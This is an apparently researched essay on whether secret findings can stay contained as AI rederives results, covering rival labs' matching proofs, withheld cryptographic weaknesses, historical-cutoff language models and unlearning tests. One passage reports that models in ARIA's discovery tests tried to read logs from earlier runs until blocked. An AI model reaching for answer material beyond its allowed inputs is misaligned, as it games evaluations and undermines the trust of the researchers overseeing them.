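On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that no method can solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the model's algorithm counts every solution to a 3-SAT problem. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), posted early the next day, presents an algorithm that also counts every solution and credits the discovery to an internal version of Claude. Anthropic dates the core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so Claude can't have learned the result from the announcement. Samoilova (2026), in the Russian science magazine N + 1, reported that the two companies reached the result independently.

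A rumour could still have played a part. If staff at one company had heard that the other was close to a solution, they would have had a good reason to use more computing power on the problem. No evidence of this has come out.

On 23 November the same two companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which is an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic published first, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

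Release dates can make two discoveries look closer together than they were. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as its rival does, because otherwise the rival takes the credit. Discoveries made weeks apart can therefore appear on the same day. Release dates can also make a copy look like a discovery. After the October announcements, researchers posted simpler proofs of the same result within days. Even so, a second full proof published on the same day as the first was very probably under way before the first came out. If so, neither company could have kept the result from the other by staying silent.

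### Matches where the AI may have had help

The best-known match of 2025 involved Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that proposes research hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about ten years working out how certain genetic elements that travel with viruses spread between species of bacteria, and had not yet published the answer. The system took two days to produce a list of hypotheses with theirs at the top. Penadés told the BBC that he had asked Google whether it had access to the team's computer, and Google said it did not (*AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, 2025).

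The system did have a large hint from the public record. New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) reported that the system's inputs included a 2023 paper in which the same team had described much of the mechanism. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces were already in print, though scattered, and that the system had put them together. People who knew an answer existed had also given it a well-chosen question. The team's ten years of work included the experiments that confirmed the hypothesis, which the system could not run.

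In that case, the team's notes were at least kept separate from the AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

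There is a similar dispute over the Navier–Stokes result. Hutchison (2026), in *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey*, reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a harder version, in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

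The public evidence doesn't settle whether Buckmaster or OpenAI is right. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's 88 hours measure how long it takes to finish a proof once someone knows a promising method, which is much less than the time needed to find the method. If OpenAI is right, two groups reached closely related results within a few months of each other.

| Result | Who reached it | Known dates | What else could explain the match |
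|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic found it on 16 October 2026; releases 26–27 October | Rumours between rivals |
| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, OpenAI | Both released 23 November 2026 | Rumours between rivals |
| Spread of genetic elements | Imperial College team, Google's co-scientist | Match announced February 2025 | The team's 2023 paper, a well-chosen question |
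| CRISPR-like enzymes | Copenhagen team, Anthropic | Anthropic announced it in September 2026 | The team's chats with Claude, human guidance |
| Navier–Stokes | Buckmaster and Alpöge, OpenAI | OpenAI published on 8 September 2026 | Word of the method, prompts to a coding tool |

The two disputes point to a kind of leak that GCHQ never had to consider. A researcher who uses a company's AI system to work on a secret finding gives the company a copy. The company may keep its promise never to look at the transcript or train on it, but the researcher can't check, and neither can anyone who later wants to know whether a matching result was independent.

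### A weakness that two companies kept quiet

The discoverers of all these results wanted to publish them. Late in 2026 the same companies made a discovery they wanted to withhold. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Anthropic published on 5 December, that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the finding is derivation-bound.

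The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how much time passed between the discoveries. The statement also does not make clear whether both companies found the same weakness.

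Private talks about AI and encryption began in the summer and stayed secret for months, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article by VandeHei (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to encryption. VandeHei writes that they had not cracked encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November. OpenAI also paused.

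Officials may have given hints in these conversations. An official who learns of a discovery at one company and then asks another to stop working on the same subject reveals to the second that there is something to find. Nobody has said that this happened, and both companies may have had their results before the talks began. But unless they release the dates of those results, the only evidence that they worked separately is their own word.

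The second company's discovery did not end the secrecy, whatever the company knew beforehand. Both companies told the same government and agreed to keep quiet, so more people were authorised to know about the discovery, but it stayed secret. Containment would have failed if the second finder had been a criminal group or an academic who wanted to publish.

The companies don't expect to keep the secret for good. In their statement, they note that "American labs are not the only research labs" and urge everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. These algorithms use different mathematics, which the weaknesses don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and their critical systems sooner. Once users have left the old algorithms, it will matter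 much less who knows how to attack them.

By that standard, the secret may need to last only until the slowest important user has switched. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that means about seven months. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities have set the start of 2031 as the goal for the wider switch, so most organisations may depend on the secret for about four years.

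Switching algorithms protects only future messages. The NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by Steven Bellovin, notes that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. If an adversary recorded such a secret in 2026, encrypted with one of the weak algorithms, the weakness would have to stay contained until 2101. If containment had a steady 2 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of it lasting that long would be 0.98⁷⁵, or about 22 per cent. The yearly chance of failure is probably much higher for a weakness that two companies found within months of each other. A delay long enough to protect online shopping would therefore do little to protect the most sensitive messages that adversaries have already collected.

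### What the warnings gave away

Before any official spoke, people had reason to suspect something, and anyone following the debate about AI and encryption already knew roughly what to try. On 9 September, Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI mathematics might break public-key encryption. By 14 October, the cryptographer Matthew Green had predicted that AI would vastly outperform people at breaking ciphers. Schneier (2026) replied in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* with more faith in cryptographers' habit of building in large safety margins.

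In a warning on 2 December, the NSA confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The press release named neither the companies nor the algorithms, but the accompanying advisory listed algorithms to look for, because the agency had to tell operators of sensitive networks what to replace.

Within hours, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had inferred a probable target from that list. Many websites and messaging services use elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of public-key methods based on the arithmetic of points on a curve. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noticed that the list of what operators should look for included every elliptic curve except two large ones, but not RSA, the MIT method of 1977. He concluded that the popular 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

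He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a serious threat only if quantum computers had also advanced, and the government mentioned no such advance. A parallel government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread" threat. Valsorda thought this might mean that the attack works but is too expensive for most organisations.

Other specialists found the same wording less revealing. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that the agency had already specified the larger curve and long RSA keys in its 2025 guidance, so the advisory would have included them with or without a new attack. Bellovin, like Valsorda, thought some curves were no longer strong enough. He took the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers, or perhaps had proved that it is hard. But *NSA Post-Quantum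 Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and warned people about both RSA and elliptic curves. In the LessWrong post *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP*, orthonormal (2026) guessed that there was a fast method for factoring, for elliptic curves or for both, while a commenter wondered whether a security agency would soon have a working quantum computer.

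According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the Financial Times reported the next day that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the discoveries, and the companies confirmed it two days later. Britain's cybersecurity agency told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid.

Outsiders still lack the method, and they may be wrong about the target. But they know that AI found a real weakness in mathematics that anyone can study, and they have a short list of places to look, so anyone trying to rederive the result has much less to search than in the summer. The government could hardly have avoided this, since its warning had to be specific enough to tell operators what to replace first.

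A more speculative theory is that AI rediscovered a result that had been secret for much longer. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, notes that in 2015 the NSA dropped a popular 256-bit curve from its approved list, restored RSA to it, and told suppliers that had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on switching. Wang suspects that the agency already knew of an attack on the smaller curves and kept it secret to use for surveillance.

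In 2015 the agency gave the threat of quantum computers as its reason. Wang finds this unconvincing because such machines were then a distant prospect and would have threatened RSA as well. No direct evidence supports Wang's theory, and the British agency described the discovery as new, which counts against it, though an agency that had exploited the weakness for a decade would be unlikely to admit it. If Wang is right, the secret was kept from human cryptographers for at least eleven years, and then two AI laboratories discovered it within months.

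### The title behind the hash

Anthropic had also used AI to study lattice cryptography, the basis for several post-quantum standards. It first shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, on 16 November, and published them on 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning. The results are unrelated to the withheld weaknesses.

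By then rumours had been circulating for some time. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and researchers' claims to have seen the findings. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title. A hash function turns any text into a short string that is practically impossible to reverse. Because the same text always gives the same string, Hoskinson could later reveal the title and prove that he had known it when he posted the hash.

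Michael DeBono recovered the title before Anthropic announced the paper. According to Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until one produced the right hash. The sixteen-word title begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices". Any wrong word would have changed the hash, but specialists' titles follow conventions, and the rumours had already narrowed the subject. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it.

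The title revealed the main result, including which lattices the attack works on and roughly how its running time grows, but not the algorithm. Aaronson, who works on the theory of quantum computing, wrote that he would have to wait for the paper to learn how the algorithm worked. DeBono could also check each guess against the hash instantly and with certainty, which people rederiving a secret can rarely do.

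Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic hadn't just released the paper once the rumours started, since the attack posed no imminent threat. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) supports him on the lack of danger. It found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer to break even the weakest settings of the current standards, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need, so the two weeks of secrecy did not protect any working system from it.

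The delay gave CIRG time to estimate, with help from AI models, the resources the attack would need, and to advise people on the day of publication to keep moving to the new standards. Without this advice, some organisations might have read the paper's title and stayed with older algorithms that are easier to attack. But Anthropic could have released the paper with a plain warning that the attack was impractical, and the estimate could have followed later. The silence let people confuse the lattice result with worse possibilities. Aaronson had also heard rumours of immediate dangers, and couldn't confirm or dismiss them. Both the joint statement and the press had to explain afterwards that there were two separate discoveries.

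### Would slowing the research help?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, thinks it would not. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that people should disclose a dangerous discovery carefully, especially when defenders need time to respond. She objects to slowing discovery itself. Nobody can assume, she argues, that mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories, so holding back legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar ones. She adds that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it. (Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.)

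Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument with approval in their joint statement, even though, according to Reuters, both had paused their own research at the NSA's request. The agency is now considering much broader limits, which Reuters' sources say would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, restrict what commercial users can do, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. If adopted, the limits would be the strictest American ones on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of encryption programs.

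Goldwasser's case is strongest if the adversaries are close behind. A pause then gives defenders little extra time, while a rival that keeps working may find the next weakness first. If the nearest adversary is years behind, a pause among the leaders could postpone the discovery by years and leave less for spies to steal. The size of the gap therefore matters a great deal to her argument if the goal is a four-year delay, but not if the goal is to keep a mathematical weakness secret for ever, because even a slow rival then has time to catch up.

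### How far behind could a rival be?

The matches are weak evidence about whether a group with fewer resources could reach the same results. In every case where two AI systems reached the same result, one system was Anthropic's and the other was OpenAI's. The two companies have comparable models and computing power, read the same literature, and compete to solve the same famous problems. When one of them can derive something, the other is often close. A university group running an older open-weight model can read the same literature but has none of the other advantages.

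Wang expects a Chinese model to find the withheld weakness within a year, but this is a guess. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by a year or less, which suggests a similar wait. But the Navier–Stokes search used thousands of agents at once, and a rival might build an equally capable model long before it could afford a search on that scale.

Even among the leading companies, matches may be less common than these cases suggest, because two companies publishing the same theorem attracts news coverage, while a result that only one can reach looks like any other discovery. No other laboratory is known to have found Anthropic's lattice attack, for example, though others had little reason to report finding it once Anthropic had published it.

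The withheld cryptographic weaknesses should eventually provide a better measurement. Many people now have a strong reason to look for them, including some whose systems are far weaker than those of the companies that found them first. If one of these people publishes an attack, outsiders can work out how long the secret lasted, provided Anthropic and OpenAI then release the dates they are withholding.

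## Can a model trained only on older knowledge reach later discoveries?

Nobody controlled what text the AI systems behind those matches had access to, so hints in that text could explain some of the matches. In a controlled test, researchers train a model only on text published before a known discovery, then see whether the model can reach the discovery itself.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, he suggested training a language model on knowledge up to 1911 and checking whether it could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

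In a more detailed protocol, experts choose a past breakthrough and assemble everything scientists knew before it. Testers then give the AI the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, without pointing it towards the facts that turned out to matter. The AI may ask for experiments, and the testers supply the results of any that were possible with the equipment of the period. To pass, the AI must give an answer formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

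This test puts the AI in roughly the position of an outsider when someone suppresses a finding, since it has the public record with one discovery missing. If it still reaches the discovery, secrecy would not have stopped anyone who owned such a system. The test is easier than uncovering a real secret in that the testers pose the question and supply data on request, but harder in that an outsider today can draw on a century of science that the AI may not see.

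### Three models of the past

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closest to running the test. His project, Machina Mirabilis, produced GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters that learned from about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. As *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes, Hla gave one version extra training on physics texts of the period, then on examples of questions and answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. (He also released GPT-1905, a model of the same size with about 40 billion tokens and a slightly later cutoff.)

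Hla described to the model phenomena that physicists could already observe in 1900, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in a lift, which led towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, an idea close to that of the photon. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the model mostly failed, imitating the prose of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

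Talkie-1930 is larger, with 13 billion parameters, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They report a much simpler test, in which they showed the model a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave it 100 attempts at each of a set of new problems. It solved only those that needed a single line or a small change to an example. For instance, when shown a function that moves every letter five places along the alphabet, it changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that moves them back.

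The third model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep modern ideas out of its conversational training as well. Each answer they trained it on could use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of common words such as "the". They tested all three models on their knowledge of events before their cutoffs and on difficult questions from school science exams, but they did not ask TypewriterLM to rediscover anything.

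| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Earlier events recalled with the right year | Hard school-science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 5.6% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 34.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 2025 | 4 billion | modern text | not tested | 51.6% |

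Most of the science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

### Later knowledge gets in

A model with a historical cutoff can reproduce a later discovery without deriving it if its training data contains later text. An early version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation. The final version still has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and his co-authors had filtered the text for anachronisms, but later text can get through when libraries record wrong dates or publishers add new introductions to old books. Luo and colleagues traced their own model's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a series whose volumes were all catalogued under the date of the first, which was before 1913.

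Scanning also causes problems. Levine and colleagues found that modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software avoids this, but it makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30 per cent as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises that to 70 per cent. Modern chatbots are another source of contamination. Hla trained GPT-1900 to follow instructions using answers written by a modern model, and the Talkie team used Claude to judge their model's answers.

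The measured leaks look small. Luo and colleagues found that at most 0.1 per cent of events after the cutoff were dated to the right year, or 0.9 per cent by a looser standard. But a model that can date only 6 per cent of the events it should know would probably also fail to date most of the leaked ones. A test of general relativity also needs a much cleaner corpus than a test of general knowledge, since one misdated popular article about Einstein could give away the answer.

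### The models are too weak to fail informatively

A model can also fail because it is weak rather than because the discovery is hard. TypewriterLM barely beats guessing on school science, and Talkie does worse than a modern model less than a third of its size. Nobody would expect either model to derive general relativity, even if a frontier system could do it easily. Their failures are therefore almost no evidence about whether a secret is safe from the AI of 2026.

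Part of Talkie's weakness comes from the old text it was trained on. Levine and his co-authors built a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing but trained it on text from the web, and it did better on average. About half the gap disappeared when they left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

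They expect to gather more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far less capable than the systems that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Because the supply of historical text is finite, a historical model as capable as frontier systems would have to get most of its ability from other training. Its makers would have to show that this training was also free of later science.

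### Removing one result from a modern model

The other approach is to start with a strong model and remove later knowledge. Telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1911 doesn't do this reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that later knowledge still affects the answers, especially when it is indirectly related to the question. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) controls which documents a model looks up, but lists what the model has already learned as an unsolved threat to the paper's results.

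Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a stricter method. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, and developers mostly use it for privacy, copyright or safety. Yang would use it to test discovery, in four steps:

1. Choose a result, such as a theorem or an algorithm.
2. List its "forget-closure", meaning every statement and paraphrase of the result, the intermediate results that lead to it, and the chains of reasoning that would recover it.
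3. Make the model unlearn the whole list, and check that rewording a question or retraining slightly does not bring any of it back.
4. Give the model basic axioms and tools, and ask it to derive the result in a form that a computer can check.

One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way of finding a word in a text. After unlearning the algorithm and everything that explains it, the model would have to write an efficient search program that passes hidden tests. Yang reports no experiments. The method also depends on unlearning that removes knowledge, but existing techniques often only suppress it.

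The second step has a further difficulty. In mathematics the axioms lead to every theorem, so removing everything that leads to a result would leave the model nothing to work with. The tester has to decide how much to remove, and for containment it is natural to remove much less than Yang suggests. Someone who suppresses a finding normally leaves its prerequisite science in print, so a model that fails without both the finding and that science might still succeed with what outsiders actually have. A success would be much stronger evidence, because the model would have needed less than outsiders already have.

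### New names and invented worlds

A cheaper approach is to use an existing model and disguise the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's terminology, and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. A model that solves a puzzle without recognising it has reasoned its way to the solution, but the tester may not notice if the disguise fails and the model recognises the puzzle.

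Changing the names in a test can greatly lower a model's score. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two rival theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory. The model was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials with the real names, but only 48 per cent of the time, about chance, when every name was changed. The paper concludes that the model was recalling history instead of judging the theories.

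The model always got the relativity pair right, even under false names, so it may have recognised the physics. False names also lowered its score on two constructed episodes from 83 to 25 per cent. It presumably had no history of those episodes to recall, which suggests that familiar names helped in some other way too. The test also covers just one fairly small model, which had to choose between theories that someone else had supplied.

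Researchers at ARIA, a British government research funding agency, invented scientific laws so that they could test strong models that hadn't already seen the answers in training. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ from the laws on Earth. Frontier models had up to 24 hours to propose hypotheses and run simulated experiments. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

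The scores are somewhat generous, since ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules. But the answers were unpublished, so the models could not have learned them in training. In some early runs, the models tried to read logs from previous runs, until the researchers blocked access. The results apply more directly to data-bound findings, because the models got their data from instruments. An outsider with the same model but no laboratory could not get such data for a real secret.

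### Inferring what a censor removed

Deleting a fact from a model's training text may leave clues to it in other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could put such clues together. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on the distances and directions between well-known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". They never told the model that City 50337 was Paris, and they used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from it.

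A person with a globe could identify the city from its distances to known places. One distance places the city on a circle, a second narrows it to at most two points, and a third usually decides between them. The model had to do this without writing down any steps or seeing the distances again when it answered. It still often named the city or its country and answered questions about the local food, performing well above the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both were unreliable on harder tasks, such as inferring some mathematical functions from examples.

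*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025), a follow-up the next year, found similarly mixed results. The researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots and then showed it replies in the style of one of them. The model correctly inferred the name of the chatbot that always replied in German, but did poorly with the one that gave only wrong yes-or-no answers and the one that favoured words beginning with vowels.

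These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of ability, because reasoning models can look up the clues and work through them in writing. They still show why deleting a sentence may not delete the fact it states. In both experiments, however, the answer was something already described in the model's training data, either a famous city or a chatbot. Recognising Paris from its distances is a much smaller step than thinking of something that has no name yet.

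### Can a language model find a new premise?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models cannot take that larger step. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. In the most creative cases of abduction, the explanation is a premise nobody had stated. He thinks language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that produced general relativity.

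His case rests on how little evidence Einstein had. Newton's theory of gravity was so accurate that a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce. The theory's one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet.

The important clue had been in print since Newton. If m_i is a body's resistance to being pushed and m_g is the strength with which gravity pulls it, then

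m_i a = m_g g, so a = (m_g / m_i) g,

where a is the body's acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. All bodies fall at the same rate because the two masses are equal, and by Einstein's time experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory offers no reason for it. Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this premise by imagining physical sensations, which a model that has only read text cannot do. He expects that AI would need to experiment inside realistic simulations of the world.

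Zahavy concedes that a modern language model, given Einstein's premises, could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed that these did not agree with Newton's in the simplest case.

An experiment by Vafa, Chang, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), seems to support part of Zahavy's argument. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion, and it predicted orbits accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. Zhang Jiaxin adds that it produced a different wrong law for each planetary system, whereas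 Newton's single law covers them all. So a model can make good predictions without having found the law behind them. However, this transformer had learned only from orbits, without mathematics books, scratch paper or a way to test a guess. An AI agent in late 2026 has all three, so the experiment is weak evidence about what such an agent could do with the same data.

### Set against the mathematics of 2026

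In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. According to Zhang Jiaxin, Mullainathan considers this genuine conceptual progress because the system introduced small new abstractions. Mullainathan also says that, unlike Einstein's leap, the disproof combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

In the autumn, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models went further and found 3-SAT algorithms that contradicted an assumption on which many computer scientists had built their work. Reading the literature therefore did not limit the models to what researchers expected. Anyone who thinks "recombination" means only minor variations on known results has to explain how it settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics and computer science.

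These results don't refute Zahavy's narrower claim. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences and treats the proof of a stated conjecture as deduction. People had posed each of these problems long before, and the axioms were fixed. Solving them didn't require recognizing, as Einstein did, that an accepted theory needed replacing even though it worked.

The word "structurally" is harder to defend. In ARIA's worlds, GPT-5.5 had to propose rules that no textbook contained, and in chemistry it found them all. It knew there were rules to find and had plenty of data, so its situation was still very different from the one in 1907. But the result suggests that the difference is one of degree, and it may shrink as models improve.

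### What dangerous findings have needed

Zahavy's argument matters for containment only if dangerous findings need new premises, and most of those with known histories did not. The Livermore physicists designed a fission bomb from physics that was already in print. Diffie combined two existing techniques to create public-key cryptography, and differential cryptanalysis rests on simple arithmetic. A weapon or an attack usually works because accepted science is right, and its inventor has to find an arrangement that works.

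Others quickly reached even the two ideas that looked most like leaps. Public-key cryptography took them about five years, and the design of the hydrogen bomb took about three, though Soviet physicists may have had help with the bomb.

New premises can matter earlier, by opening up a field. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced such premises, and nuclear weapons depend on what physicists learned from them. But the premises were already widely published by the time anyone realized that this physics could produce a weapon, so a government that wanted to hide the bomb could hide only the later steps, which could be worked out by combining existing knowledge.

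These cases may make leaps look rarer than they are, because secrets that can be recovered only by a leap are less likely to have become public. If such secrets exist, and if Zahavy is right about language models, AI does not threaten them the way it threatens other secrets. They would still be unusually easy to leak. Einstein's premise, for example, fits in one sentence, and Zahavy thinks AI could plausibly work out much of the rest.

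## Which findings follow from public knowledge and which need new data?

Einstein's main clue to general relativity had been in print for two centuries, so physicists mostly lacked an idea. Other discoveries depend on a number that nobody has measured yet, which no idea can replace. A finding is derivation-bound if the public record already settles it and data-bound if it doesn't, but it isn't obvious what "settles" means. The record may determine an answer that no computer could ever work out, or it may leave a question only slightly open.

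### Short programs and long computations

Suppose someone publishes the product of two large prime numbers, as users of the MIT encryption method do. Only one pair of primes gives that product, so the published number determines both. A program of a few lines can find them by trying one divisor after another, though it might have to run for longer than the universe has existed. Now suppose someone rolls a die 1,000 times in private and writes down the results. However long a program runs, it has to contain that list in some form to print it.

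Kolmogorov complexity can measure this difference. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the conditional version, K(x|P), as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops when given P as input. Here x is the finding and P is the public record. For the primes, K(x|P) is small but the program runs for a very long time, which marks a hard derivation-bound finding. For the die rolls, K(x|P) is about 2,600 bits, and a value this large marks a data-bound finding.

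Running time needs a careful definition, because a program with the answer already written into it always runs fast. The physicist Charles Bennett's concept of logical depth deals with this by ignoring programs much longer than the shortest one. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) gives a version of his definition, which becomes, with the public record as input:

depth of x at level b = the shortest running time of any program that computes x from P and is at most b bits longer than K(x|P).

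In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls one object deep relative to another if every near-shortest program that computes the first from the second is slow. A finding that follows from public knowledge is protected by the difficulty of deriving it only if it is deep relative to the public record.

Computation cannot add information in this sense. If f is any procedure, then K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is a constant, so the output is never much more complex than the input and the procedure together. Finzi and colleagues point out the odd result that, by this measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing when it reached superhuman strength at chess, because it started with only the rules and played against itself. They explain that the measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Anyone else can know the rules of chess without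 being able to play well, and a derivation-bound finding can likewise be secret from everyone who hasn't done the work of deriving it.

The measure doesn't work for very short answers. If the finding is "yes", a very short program can print it, whether the question was about prime numbers or a virus. An outsider could write that program and another that prints "no", and still not know which to believe. One remedy is to let x include whatever would convince a sceptic, such as a proof. Another is to count how many answers the record leaves open.

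Nobody can calculate K(x|P) in general. The holder of a secret can show that a finding is derivation-bound by deriving it, but usually cannot prove the opposite. A theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which Finzi and colleagues discuss, shows that any given set of axioms has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot be used to prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. So no one can prove that a long secret cannot be derived by reasoning. The holder may still have excellent grounds for believing it, especially if the secret was generated by rolling dice, because the chance that a random string has a description 20 bits shorter than itself is less than one in a million.

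### Ten missing bits

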